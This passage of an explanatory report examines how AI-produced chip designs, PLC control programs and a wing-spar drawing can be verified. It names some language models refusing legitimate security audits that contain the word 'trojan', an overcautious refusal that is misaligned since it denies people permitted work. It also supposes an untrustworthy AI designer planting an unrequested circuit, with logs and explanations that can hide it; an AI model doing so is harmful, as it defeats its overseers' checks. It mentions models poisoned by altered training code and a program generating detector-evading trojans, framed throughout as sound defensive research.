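Practical tests are far smaller. In May 2026, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) described an improved version of the agent. Among other things, this version designed a circuit that adds and subtracts 32-bit floating-point numbers, which computers use to represent fractions and very large or small values. The agent spent most of its effort testing this circuit and generated 918,000 test cases, some random and some chosen because they are known to cause trouble. These covered about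 one in every 20 trillion possible pairs of inputs.

Even such a small sample is useful, because most mistakes in an arithmetic circuit make a large share of its answers wrong. If a missing connection makes one multiplication in a hundred go wrong, testing a few hundred random pairs will almost certainly reveal it.

The division flaw in Intel's Pentium affected far fewer inputs. The processor divided numbers by a method similar to long division and looked up each digit of the answer in a table of more than a thousand entries. Five entries contained 0 instead of 2. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed the effect while adding up the reciprocals of certain prime numbers. Others soon found simpler examples. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

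Intel estimated that a random division had a one in 9 billion chance of giving a wrong result. By the 3/*n* rule, a tester would need about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. A set of 918,000 random tests would have had about a one in 10,000 chance of revealing one. At a thousand simulated divisions per second, 27 billion would take ten months. A finished Pentium could run them in a few hours, but only after manufacture, and the tester would still need a reliable source of correct answers.

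Chip makers concluded from the costly replacement programme that testing alone was inadequate for arithmetic. Intel expanded its use of formal verification, in which a computer-checked mathematical proof covers every input at once. Its competitor AMD commissioned a proof of the division routine in its K5 processor.

### Designs without an outside reference

Spike was available because RISC-V is a public standard that many people already use. A new kind of chip may have no equivalent of Spike. Verkor's later designs show what an agent can use instead.

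One was a circuit for AES, a standard encryption method. The agent checked it against an established software library, using published test cases and about 100,000 random ones. The library was as independent a reference as Spike, and the encrypted outputs had to match exactly. For the floating-point circuit, the agent wrote its own model of the correct answers, based on NumPy, a widely used math library. The brief allowed the circuit to treat extremely small numbers as zero, which NumPy normally does not do, so in those cases the expected answer depended on the agent's own code.

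The most ambitious design, VerTQ, implements TurboQuant, a method Google announced in March 2026 for compressing the memory a language model uses while it writes. Krishna and colleagues knew of no existing hardware for it. They gave the agent a software version, but the circuit used less precise arithmetic in places to save space, so its results differed slightly from the software's even when it worked as intended. The agent therefore had to investigate each difference. Most were acceptable rounding, but one came from a formula for exponentials that was too inaccurate for some inputs. A tester who accepted all small differences could have missed it.

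The VerTQ tests were also short. Because few computers were available for simulation, the agent could run the full language model on only 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of context. Krishna and colleagues would have liked to try around 32,000. The tests could have missed an error that builds up over a long text.

If no suitable software exists, an agent may write the reference as well as the circuit. Goli, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDV*, warn that tests can then pass without properly checking anything, because the reference is wrong. For part of the job, they avoid this problem by taking the expected answers from a register map. Many circuits come with this document, which lists each control setting, its address and its starting value. An ordinary program turns the map into a checking model, so a language model cannot invent the values.

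This protects only the behaviour the map describes. The language model still writes the tests for other features. With the best of three models, the tests ran 74.5% of the lines of circuit description on average, and a line that runs can still produce a wrong result that no test checks.

For the remaining behaviour, somebody has to write a second reference from the specification, preferably without seeing the agent's version. If the two references disagree, at least one is wrong or the specification is ambiguous. They may still share an error when they agree, as some of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

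## Searching finished chips for unauthorised changes

Most companies that design chips do not own a factory. They send a design file, which gives the position of every component, to a manufacturer called a foundry, which makes the chips. Someone at the foundry, or anyone who handles the file or the chips on the way, could make malicious changes, known as hardware trojans. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) tested how well a customer could find these trojans by photographing the chips and comparing the pictures with the design file.

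### Forty changes on four chips

The researchers needed chips that differed from their design files, but nobody can rearrange a finished chip. Thorben Moos, a member of the team, still had the files for several chips he had designed for his doctorate. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, he altered the files instead of the chips. Other team members then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

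A digital chip consists mostly of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation. Filler cells, which perform none, occupy the gaps. Moos made ten changes at random positions in each chip's design file, some involving "added" cells and others "replaced" ones. For an added cell, the altered file showed a filler where the real chip had a working cell. For a replaced cell, it showed the wrong type of working cell. Each file had four added cells and six replaced ones, as the results table in Puschner and colleagues' conference slides shows. The slides reverse these numbers in one place, but the record of the published data, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, matches the table, listing four exchanged filler cells and six exchanged standard cells per file.

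The cells lie in the lowest layer of a chip, beneath the wiring, so the searchers removed the silicon from the back by milling and etching. They then took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope. Software stitched the pictures together and lined them up with the file. The stitching had distorted the image into a slight trapezoid, so the alignment had to correct this as well as shift, rotate and scale the image.

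A program then cut out the picture of each cell. Where the file showed a filler, the program looked for vias, which are small vertical metal connections that appear as bright spots. Fillers have none. For working cells, it used one cell of each type as a reference, compared it with every other cell the file labelled as that type, and flagged any that matched poorly.

Puschner and colleagues report these results, with chips named after their manufacturing process (smaller numbers mean finer detail):

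| Chip | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Real changes among flagged cells | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 10 of 146 (7%) | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 10 of 16 (63%) | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 10 of 25 (40%) | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 7 of 367 (2%) | 36 hours |
| All | 3,410,580 | 37 of 40 | 517 | 37 of 554 (7%) | 146 hours |

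All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The program found every added cell. These are easier to find because a working cell looks quite different from a filler.

Endres Puschner told the university that the results gave cause for "cautious optimism", and the caution is justified because the samples were small. The searchers found all 30 changes on the three older chips, but by the 3/*n* rule that result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 10%. On the 28-nanometre chip they found three of six replaced cells, which is compatible with a true detection rate between about 12% and 88%. The changes were also chosen at random, which someone who wanted to do harm would not do, so the detection rate for deliberate changes could be lower.

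### One flagged cell in fifteen

Puschner also called the number of false alarms very good for so many cells. As a rate per cell, it is. The program wrongly flagged 517 of about 3.4 million unchanged cells, or one in 6,600. But only one cell in 85,000 had really changed, so the false alarms still far outnumbered the discoveries:

real changes ÷ all flagged cells = 37 ÷ (37 + 517) = 37 ÷ 554 ≈ 6.7%

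About one in 15 flagged cells was a real change. For half of the flagged cells to be real changes, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 92,000.

A customer would probably face worse odds, because a real chip may contain one change or none. Judging by the study, if a 28-nanometre chip had a single replaced cell, the program would have roughly an even chance of flagging it, along with about 360 unchanged cells. It would flag about the same number on a chip that nobody had touched, so a long list of flagged cells is not evidence of tampering until a person has examined them. At five minutes per cell, examining all 554 flagged cells in the study would take 46 hours, which is modest next to the 146 hours of imaging. When lives depend on a chip, it makes sense to accept many false alarms in order to miss fewer changes.

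Dust or debris affected 161 cells, and cleaner working conditions would remove many of those false alarms. Cleaner conditions might also prevent missed changes, since a single hair can cover a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip.

The published images allowed others to try different methods. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) compared only the positions of the vias. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples and used the vias that appeared in most of them as the reference, so that a speck on one cell could not distort it. They then flagged any cell that matched another type clearly better than the type named in the file.

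This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first team had missed. On the 28-nanometre chip it reduced the false alarms among working cells from 343 to 91, so about one flagged cell in 16 had actually been replaced, compared with one in 115 before. But on the 65-nanometre chip it misclassified bright blemishes as vias and raised more than 5,000 false alarms, where the older method had raised six. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two methods together. They already had the earlier results, so finding all 24 cells is weaker evidence than it would be in a blind search.

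Some cells with different functions look alike in microscope images, so better microscopes alone will not reveal every unauthorised change. Dorschel and colleagues advise designers of critical chips to avoid those cells. They expect the problem to grow as manufacturing processes shrink, though they had only one chip from each process.

### Destroyed samples and large chips

Milling and etching destroy the chip, so a customer can examine only samples and has to infer the state of the chips that go into service. This inference is sound if the foundry made all the chips from the same masks, the stencils that carry the pattern, and nobody swapped any chips afterwards. It is weak if only some chips differ. If one chip in a hundred has a change, four chips picked at random will all be unchanged 96% of the time (0.99<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.96).

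The areas examined were also small, between 1 and 2 square millimetres per chip. The 28-nanometre images took about 37 hours per square millimetre. A large AI processor can cover 800 square millimetres, and imaging it at that rate would take one microscope more than three years. Puschner and colleagues conclude that their approach scales to large chips, and in principle a customer could divide the job among many microscopes. Computing adds little time, since the detection programs took only 14 hours for all four chips.

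### Tests that leave the chip intact

Customers can test every chip they receive if the test does no damage. The simplest such test is a functional test, which compares the chip's outputs with the correct ones. It is cheap, and Dorschel and colleagues recommend it as a routine complement to inspection. Like the simulated tests of VerCore, a functional test can reveal a change only if one of the inputs triggers that change. Engineers can choose better inputs if they know the chip's internal design.

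A second approach measures side effects of the chip's work, such as its power consumption, its radio emissions or the time its signals take. Added circuitry draws some current, so an altered chip may have a slightly different "fingerprint" even when its outputs are correct. Dakshi Agrawal and colleagues, who proposed this in 2007, suggested measuring a few chips, taking them apart to confirm that they matched the design, and using their readings as the reference for the rest, which can then be tested without damage.

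Unauthorised changes, known as hardware trojans, make only small differences to a chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions, and ordinary variation between chips can hide them. According to the description of the *Hardware Trojan Power & EM Side-Channel dataset*, most methods that look for these differences rely on a trusted identical chip for comparison and struggle to detect subtle trojans that stay inactive during the test.

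Engineers can also monitor a chip in service to detect a trojan when it activates or to limit the damage. This requires no trusted chip, but it needs a rule for recognising wrong behaviour. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *COVERT*, regard monitoring as an additional layer and prefer to check the chip before use. Their preference is especially reasonable for machinery whose first failure could be irreversible, because a monitor that only raises an alarm may do so too late.

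Designers can try to make a layout harder to alter. However, in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025) found that the highly optimised 7-nanometre layouts of four competing defence teams still had some exploitable weaknesses.

### When the design file is in doubt

Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is benign and free of backdoors. Dorschel and colleagues make the same assumption, which they say rules out untrustworthy employees at the design company, subverted design software, and malicious circuit blocks from outside suppliers. It also rules out an untrustworthy AI system designing the chip.

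Comparing a chip with its design file can reveal that they differ, but not which of them is right. In the Bochum study, the chips were genuine and the design files were wrong, yet the comparison worked just as it would have if the files had been right and the chips wrong. A customer who finds a difference blames the chip only because they assume the file is correct.

Suppose an AI system designs a processor and the design file contains a circuit that nobody asked for. An honest foundry will reproduce that circuit on every chip, so microscope images of the chips will match the file. If the customer took apart a few chips to obtain a reference for power measurements, those chips will contain the circuit too. The chips could therefore pass both checks despite the flaw.

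Imaging is still worth doing for an AI-designed chip. If the images match the design file well, the foundry is much less likely to have introduced a fault, and the remaining doubt is about the file itself. A file is far easier to investigate than a chip because any number of reviewers can search a copy without destroying anything.

However, these reviewers lack a trusted reference for the design. A simulator such as Spike shows what results a processor should produce, but not which of its million cells should be there. When people design a chip, a reviewer who finds a puzzling block can ask several of them about it separately and look up when and why it was added. An AI designer can also supply an explanation and a full log of its work, but both may come from the system whose work is in doubt.

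If the AI system modified an existing design, as the Berkeley agents did with BOOM, the reviewers can compare the new version with the old one and concentrate on what changed. Every intended improvement also appears as a difference, so this works best when the changes are few.

### Searching the design itself

Software can search a design without a reference to compare it with by looking for code that resembles known trojans. In *TrojanLoC*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model trained on circuit descriptions to turn each module into a list of numbers. They trained a smaller program to classify modules as clean or altered from these lists, and another to point out suspicious lines of code.

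They reported an F1 score of 0.99 for recognising altered modules. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of flagged modules that really are altered, with recall *R*, the share of altered modules that the program flags:

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1, but a high score means less when most of the test cases are positive. About 80% of the modules in this test contained a trojan, so a program that flagged every module would have a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.89. One of the older detectors in the comparison scored slightly lower, at 0.88.

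TrojanLoC did much better than that, but in ordinary use, where altered modules would be rare, most of the modules it flagged would probably be clean. With precision and recall both at 0.99, and 800 altered modules in every 1,000, the program finds 792 of them and wrongly flags 8 of the 200 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 4%. At that rate, in a design with 1,000 modules of which one is altered, it would flag about 40 clean modules and, very probably, the altered one. A reviewer could still find that useful, since reading 41 modules is much less work than reading 1,000.

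This calculation assumes that the program works as well on a real processor as in the test, which is uncertain. The clean designs came from public code and teaching material. Each had a single top-level module, and the modules averaged only about 110 lines, so the test could not include flaws that arise from the interaction of several large modules. GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025, wrote all the trojans in both the training and the test examples. Xiao and colleagues removed telltale comments and variable names so that the program could not use them to identify trojans. The program could still have learned to recognise other patterns in GPT-4.1's code, and the test did not measure how well it detects trojans written by a different model or a skilled person.

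The test also included only deliberate changes in four known categories, such as leaking information or slowing the circuit down. A mistake by an AI designer may not fit any of them. For example, a wrong entry in a division table, like the one in the Pentium, is an ordinary line of data.

The program was less accurate at identifying individual altered lines, with an F1 score of up to 0.89. But when it ranked lines from most to least suspicious, the altered ones consistently appeared in the top 3% to 5%, so a reviewer would have to read about five lines of a 110-line module.

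Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri (2026) review this field more widely in *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems*. All three also worked on TrojanLoC, which they rate highly, but other work they describe gives grounds for caution. Learned detectors miss some kinds of trojan. In one exercise, a program produced trojans that got past an older type of detector 83% of the time. A model used for chip design may also have learned from deliberately altered examples if it was trained on public code. It may then produce flawed circuits that pass the usual functional checks, even when the company using it is honest.

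Knechtel and colleagues also discuss contaminated benchmarks, meaning test problems that a model has already seen in training. One investigation found contamination rates near 100% in most commercial models for standard tests of circuit writing. A high score on such a test may reflect memory more than skill. The same concern could apply to TrojanLoC, whose clean designs came from public sources that its language models may already have seen. Knechtel and colleagues favour private tests that change continually.

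They also report that some general-purpose language models refuse legitimate requests for a security audit if the request contains words such as "trojan". A reviewer who plans to rely on such a model should check beforehand whether it will carry out the audit.

### Rare events in a processor nobody can open

Buyers of ready-made processors usually receive neither the design file nor a trusted chip. Hasan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 98% of the microelectronic components in defence equipment are bought ready-made. Their method, COVERT, instead uses the processor's public instruction set and another developer's open-source processor that follows it.

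Hasan and colleagues first ran ordinary benchmark programs on a simulation of an open-source processor and noted which internal events were rare, such as a program reading from a misaligned memory address. Ordinary tests would seldom activate any circuitry that responds to these events. A language model then wrote short programs to cause each event. If a program failed to compile or did not cause the event, the model received the error and tried again. Finally, they ran the successful programs on two other processors, whose designs the language model had not used.

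The programs triggered 253 of the 304 rarest events (83%) in the first of these, and 86 of 101 (85%) in the second, which has a similar instruction set. Results were best for decoding and arithmetic, and worse for fetching instructions and reading memory, where an event may depend on a long history of activity.

The method suits AI-designed processors that follow a public instruction set, because the tests come from an unrelated design and the AI designer has no part in writing them. But Hasan and colleagues counted how many events the tests triggered rather than how many trojans they caught. Triggering an event helps only if somebody then notices that the processor has done something wrong. Comparing the processor's results with those of an outside simulator could reveal an error, but it would not reveal a secret leaking through timing or power consumption.

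All the processors in the study were also open-source designs running in simulation, so Hasan and colleagues could count the events inside them. A buyer with a sealed chip could run the same programs but could not see which events they had triggered. The list would also leave out events that occur only in the new processor, so if an AI designer has added an unusual feature, tests derived from existing processors are least likely to reach it.

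## Factory control programs written by language models

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives machinery in a plant. While running, it repeats a short cycle called a scan, which *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes. The controller first copies every sensor reading into memory, and the copy stays fixed for the rest of the scan. It then runs its program on those readings and sends the results to the valves, motors and lamps. Finally, it handles communications and resets the watchdog, a timer that aborts a scan if it takes too long. A scan typically lasts 1 to 100 milliseconds.

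A PLC program has memory, as a processor does, and its outputs also affect its later inputs. If it opens a valve, the pressure falls, and the next scan reads the lower pressure. To predict what the program will do, a reviewer therefore has to know how the plant responds as well as what the program computes.

Language models now write such programs, often in Structured Text, a PLC language that resembles Pascal.

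### A gripper that lifts too early

Suppose a language model writes a program for a machine that picks up a workpiece. The program tells the gripper to close, waits a fixed time, and then raises the lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper takes longer than that to close, the lift rises without the workpiece. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *PLCWorld* to explain why they test PLC programs on a simulated plant.

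In one task, the gripper needs between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to take hold. A program that waited 0.15 seconds would pass every test on a fast gripper but fail on a slow one. The task also provides a sensor that shows when the gripper is holding the product. A program that waits for this signal works at either speed.

A test can expose the fault only if the simulated machinery responds to the program's commands. PLCWorld does this with three calculations per scan:

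(*C*<sub>t+1</sub>, *Y*<sub>t</sub>) = Exec(*C*<sub>t</sub>, *X*<sub>t</sub>)

*P*<sub>t+1</sub> = F(*P*<sub>t</sub>, *Y*<sub>t</sub>, *θ*<sub>t</sub>)

*X*<sub>t+1</sub> = H(*P*<sub>t+1</sub>, *θ*<sub>t+1</sub>)

*X* stands for the sensor readings, *C* for the program's memory, *Y* for its commands, *P* for the state of the plant, and *θ* for the conditions of the test, such as outside requests. The first line runs the program, the second updates the plant's state, and the third computes the next readings from that state. A test that fed the program a prepared list of readings would leave out the last two lines, so the readings could show a firm grip regardless of what the program had done.

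### One hundred tasks on a simulated plant

Kim and colleagues based their 100 tasks on 2,201 documents from industry, including PLC project files, drawings and manuals. Half the tasks involve moving devices into position, and half involve handling workpieces. An easy task involves one basic function, such as gripping a product. A medium task combines functions that depend on one another, and a hard one has independent jobs that share equipment or space. Each task has several test conditions, such as different starting positions or response times, for a total of 473 pairs of task and condition.

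Four practising engineers reviewed the tasks, and Kim and colleagues revised 18 of them in response. When they tested the scoring, correct programs passed under all 473 conditions, and each of 542 deliberately faulty programs triggered the rule it was written to break.

PLCWorld scores success and safety separately. A program succeeds if the plant reaches its goal by the deadline and goes through any required steps in order. It violates safety if it breaks a stated rule at any point, for instance by moving a device when an interlock forbids it, even if the plant later recovers. Both scores are needed because a program that never moves anything breaks few safety rules, and a program can still finish its job after breaking one.

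Six language models each wrote three programs per task, with one attempt at each and no tools. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, succeeded in 83.96% of easy cases and 84.09% of medium ones, but only 24.51% of hard ones. Coordination between jobs may not explain the whole drop, because the hard tasks also have far more inputs and outputs, up to 146 compared with at most 12 in the easy ones. Slow programs explain very little of the drop, since GPT-5.5's overall success rate rose only from 62.65% to 63.99% when Kim and colleagues doubled the time allowed for completion.

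They also tested four published workflows that add steps around a language model, such as compiling the program, trying to prove properties of it, and repairing it. The workflows were LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC, and one that Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *SemaPLC*. All four used GPT-5.5.

Before any program ran, a simple check confirmed that it was well formed, declared the right inputs and outputs, and did not try to overwrite a sensor reading. The execution gap is the share of cases that passed this check and still went wrong:

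execution gap = accepted cases with a task failure, a safety violation or both ÷ all accepted cases

For GPT-5.5, 1,393 cases passed the check. In 289 of them the program failed without breaking a safety rule, in 215 it failed and broke one, and in 16 it succeeded but broke one:

(289 + 215 + 16) ÷ 1,393 = 520 ÷ 1,393 ≈ 37.33%

The table gives overall results. Success is a share of all cases, while violations and the execution gap are shares of the cases that passed the check.

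| Model or workflow | Passed the check | Succeeded | Broke a safety rule | Execution gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 62.7% | 16.6% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.5% | 61.2% | 14.9% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% | 53.4% | 21.1% | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.5% | 49.2% | 26.3% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 65.1% | 38.3% | 27.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 2.2% | 26.5% | 87.7% |
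| GPT-5.5 alone, one run | 97.0% | 61.1% | 19.2% | 39.2% |
| AutoPLC | 98.7% | 63.0% | 15.6% | 40.7% |
| LLM4PLC | 99.2% | 57.9% | 19.4% | 44.3% |
| SemaPLC | 99.4% | 55.4% | 19.1% | 45.5% |
| Agents4PLC | 100% | 52.9% | 18.0% | 48.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash has the smallest execution gap, partly because more of its programs failed the initial check and dropped out of the calculation. It succeeded without a violation in 811 of all 1,419 cases, compared with 873 for GPT-5.5, so a small execution gap does not make a model the best choice.

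The initial check is light, so some gap is expected. Compiling the programs is a stricter check, but it made little difference. Among cases whose programs compiled, 44% of LLM4PLC's and 40% of AutoPLC's still failed or broke a safety rule.

The four workflows did not clearly improve on GPT-5.5 alone. AutoPLC did slightly better than the single comparison run and the other three did worse, but with only 100 tasks, any of these differences could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues also had to adapt each workflow to their benchmark and limit its computing budget, so the original versions might do better.

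### One sensor misread twice

Agents4PLC tries to prove that its programs are correct. A language model turns the task description into formal properties. A model checker then searches all the states that a model of the program can reach, looking for violations of those properties. The language model writes the properties without seeing the program, which should make them a more independent check.

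In one easy task, a gripper has to release a workpiece onto a receiver. A sensor signal called X22 turns on when the receiver has received the workpiece. GPT-5.5 took X22 to mean that the receiver was *ready* for the workpiece, and wrote a program that opened the gripper only once X22 was on. It made the same mistake in the properties that the program was checked against. They required X22 to be on whenever the gripper opened, so the program passed.

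On the simulated plant, the gripper never opened because the program was waiting for a signal that could come only after the release. The workpiece stayed in the gripper for all 1,600 scans under each of the three test conditions.

The model checker had no model of the plant, so it allowed X22 to turn on at any time. Under that assumption the gripper can open, so the checker's result was correct. A person comparing the program with the properties would also have found that they agreed. Catching the mistake required going back to the sensor's description or running the program against something that behaved like the receiver.

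The same model wrote the program and the properties from the same description, so the properties were not independent even though the model could not see the program when it wrote them. The mistake was harmless here because the machine only stopped, but misreading a signal in the same way could also let a machine move too early.

Kim and colleagues present this as one example and do not estimate how common such errors are. In their results, a proof was a poor guide to whether a program would succeed on the plant. Agents4PLC verified its properties for 11 of the 100 tasks, and those programs succeeded in 37 of 40 cases. All three failures came from the program that misread X22. The model checker found violations for another 14 tasks, but those programs succeeded at the same rate of about 92% (49 of 53 cases), so many of the reported violations may reflect faulty properties. The model checker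 ran out of time on 69 tasks, where the success rate was only 42%, so proofs were mostly unavailable for the programs that most needed checking.

### A scan that never ends

A correct safety property can still miss a dangerous program. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark of PLC programs, some of which contain deliberately planted harmful logic. Some of that logic sends the program into an infinite loop. Those programs would have passed a check against the obvious safety property for the valve.

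For example, suppose the property for the chemical tank from earlier is that no scan may end with the pressure above 8 bar and the relief valve shut. A scan that never ends can't violate this property, but the controller also never sends a new command, so a shut valve stays shut while the pressure rises.

*Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs Using ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, July 2026) presents a way to find loops that can run too long. The method adds a counter to each loop, and a model checker looks for any input that could push the count past a fixed maximum. This imitates the watchdog in a real PLC, but it works before the program reaches the plant. On one set of water-treatment programs, the method found 149 of 150 planted flaws and raised no false alarms on 150 clean programs. On a later set with harder arithmetic, it found 73 of 150 because the calculations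 took too long. Reviewers should therefore treat a check that runs out of time as inconclusive.

The method cannot find a planted flaw that lets every scan finish and violates no stated property. An honest mistake can also cause an endless loop, so it makes sense to require that every scan finishes in time, whether a person or a language model wrote the program.

### Tests on a running controller

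Engineers can also run a program on a PLC runtime, software that executes it scan by scan as a real controller would. Tu and colleagues, who work mainly at the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, included this step in SemaPLC. Its language model writes a program, sets the inputs to chosen values, and compares the outputs with the requirements. If the model then edits the program, all earlier test results become invalid and the tests have to run again. The software around the model also checks each reported pass against the log, so the model's report alone is not enough.

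In one test, a coking plant needed a control setting of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow sensor failed, with the sensor failure taking priority. An early version of the program compiled but used 2,500 for both. The model simulated low flow, got 2,500 instead of 500, and corrected the program. A program from Agents4PLC had a subtler fault. It set the value for a failed sensor first and the value for low flow afterwards, so when both conditions held, the low-flow value replaced the sensor-failure value, reversing the required priority.

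Tu and colleagues gave programs for 65 such tasks a static score and a live score, each averaged over seven language models. The static score is the percentage of expected features, such as a required number or function call, found in the program's text. For the live score, they ran each program and a hidden reference program on the same inputs and measured how often the outputs matched. SemaPLC had a static score of 81.6, and the three older workflows scored between 71.7 and 75.7. SemaPLC's live score was 52.2, and the others scored between 22.4 and 31.4. Of the older three, LLM4PLC had the highest static score but the lowest live score, so checking a program's text for expected features is a poor guide to whether the program works.

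The live score excludes outputs whose names identify them as alarms or fault signals, though on a dangerous plant those outputs may matter most.

In a separate formal verification check of 1,293 SemaPLC programs, 32 contained a standard timer, and the software reached no conclusion on any of their 174 properties. A fixed wait like the one in the gripper example normally needs a timer.

Tu and colleagues also used an existing benchmark of 117 smaller tasks. PLC engineers audited it and found defects in the answer checks for 43 of the tasks, so a correct AI-written program could have failed those checks.

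A controller runtime does not include a plant, so whoever writes the tests has to decide what each sensor would read. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that a program can pass such tests when both share a misreading, like the one of X22. In PLCWorld, SemaPLC's programs for 89 tasks passed its own checks but succeeded in only 242 of 414 cases on the simulated plant.

### Separating the proposal from the decision

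A correct control program can still do harm if somebody connects it wrongly. During commissioning, engineers have to establish what each sensor channel measures and whether the signal rises or falls as that quantity increases. If the temperature signal on a heated tank is reversed, the controller adds heat as the tank gets hotter.

İşcan (2026), in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, tested whether a small language model could work out these two facts from written requirements. A separate program, the external acceptance layer, decided whether to release the model's answer. It uses fixed grammar rules, with no language model, and releases a plan only if the text states both facts. If a fact is missing, it can ask the user one question and add the answer to the text.

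An ordinary text-reading program handled the simpler requirements, and the language model received the rest. Of those, 22 left out a fact or contradicted themselves, so no correct plan existed. The model submitted finished plans for 21 of them, and the acceptance layer rejected all 21. When İşcan ran the system without the layer, 9 of the 18 plans it delivered were wrong.

The layer released 83 plans in the main experiment, all of them correct. By the 3/*n* rule, this result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3.6%. In a later trial on new tasks, one of 146 released plans was wrong. The grammar rules had extracted nothing from a clause containing the phrase "that same head", so they missed its information about the sensor. İşcan had decided beforehand to pause the trial after any wrong release, and did so.

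When İşcan replaced the language model's plans with blank ones, the layer released the same 83 plans. The facts had come from the requirements and from a simulated user who always answered correctly. When the simulated user gave wrong answers about facts the requirements left open, the layer released 169 of 431 wrong plans. The layer can compare an answer with the requirements, but it has no access to the sensor. An engineer at the plant could determine the direction of a temperature signal by warming the sensor and watching the reading.

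The study used only text, with no hardware or working control loop, but it showed that a simple program can stop a language model from acting on invented facts if the decision is based on evidence the model did not supply. However, the layer initially rejected 20 correct plans and released 18 of them only after prompting the user.

### What a simulated plant leaves out

Manufacturers already test control software on a model of the machinery before installing it, a practice called virtual commissioning. *Multi-Agent Framework Leveraging Knowledge Graphs for Virtual Commissioning Models* (2026) describes it as an established way to reduce risk and save time on site. The models are necessarily simpler than the real machinery.

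PLCWorld does not model contact forces or the bending of parts. In the simulator, a gripper holds a workpiece if the workpiece is in the right place when the gripper finishes closing. A real gripper can crush a fragile part, or close fully on an oily one and let it slip. A program could succeed in all 473 cases and still cause either failure on a real machine. The simulator also reports only violations of the rules written into it.

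Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulated machines with measurements from real ones. They reran 5,570 cases with a second, independent program for executing Structured Text and got the same success and safety results in every case. This is good evidence that PLCWorld executes the programs correctly, but it doesn't test the plant model, which was the same in both sets of runs.

Li and colleagues collected a few direct comparisons between simulation and reality, mostly for robots. In one study, programs developed in simulation succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones, which suggests that a good simulator can be a useful guide. In another, a controller for a robotic endoscope looked sound when researchers replayed recorded data, but all 16 attempts to insert the real instrument ended in an emergency stop. A controller can therefore succeed on recorded data and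 still fail every real trial, perhaps because a recording, unlike a real instrument, does not respond to the controller.

A few physical trials can make a simulator more trustworthy. Li and colleagues describe SimEX, a system in which an AI agent used about ten minutes of real robot operation to correct its simulator, then used the simulator to diagnose failures and screen repairs. For a dangerous plant, engineers could start with measurements that are safe to make, such as how long each valve takes to move with no pressure in the pipes. Those measurements would still not show how the valves move in an emergency.

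KUKA's engineers already use SemaPLC, and Tu and colleagues say project reports show that it cut PLC development time by an average of 45%. One team wrote all the programs for an urgent order in a day and planned to commission them at the customer's site afterwards. Final acceptance still depends on tests at each plant and commissioning led by engineers.

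## An AI-drawn wing spar and its structural analysis

A spar is a beam that runs along the inside of a wing and carries much of the wing's bending load. In October 2026 Tan, an engineer at Queen's University Belfast, published a strength analysis of a spar segment drawn by a language model. The segment is aluminium, 2.4 metres long, fixed at one end and loaded at the other. It has flat flanges along the top and bottom, joined by an upright plate called the web, with four holes to save weight and three stiffening plates.

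### Letting AI output into the analysis

Tan's main rule concerns AI output that enters the analysis without a person's approval. A fixed program, the gate, must check it first, and the gate has to be sound:

gate accepts drawing *d* ⇒ *d* meets the written geometric rules

This has to hold for every drawing, whoever or whatever produced it, so the gate has to be sound even if the AI system is untrustworthy. An unreliable system would waste time, but the gate would still stop its bad drawings. The gate may also reject some good drawings, which wastes time but does not weaken the guarantee.

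The rule is useful when something is hard to make but easy to measure, such as a drawing. Comparing a computed stress with a limit is different, because checking the answer means doing the same sum again. Tan kept ordinary software for such steps. The analysis had 17 steps, under four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI produces the work and the gate checks it | 1 | Writing the drawing program |
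| Established software does the work | 6 | Solving the equations, comparing results with limits |
| AI drafts and a person accepts or rejects | 4 | The spar's dimensions, the acceptance criteria |
| A person decides, with AI advice | 6 | Choosing the loads, interpreting the results |

Tan guarantees only that a named person made and recorded the decision in the last two arrangements. That person may still be wrong, and Tan cites evidence that both experts and beginners rely too much on automated advice.

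Two other arrangements were available but not used: excluding AI from a step altogether, and accepting AI output on statistical evidence from many similar jobs. A single spar cannot provide that evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, even a claim that at most 1% of results are wrong would need about 300 accepted results, all correct. Tan also does not treat agreement between several models as proof, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

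### Twenty-three checks on a drawing

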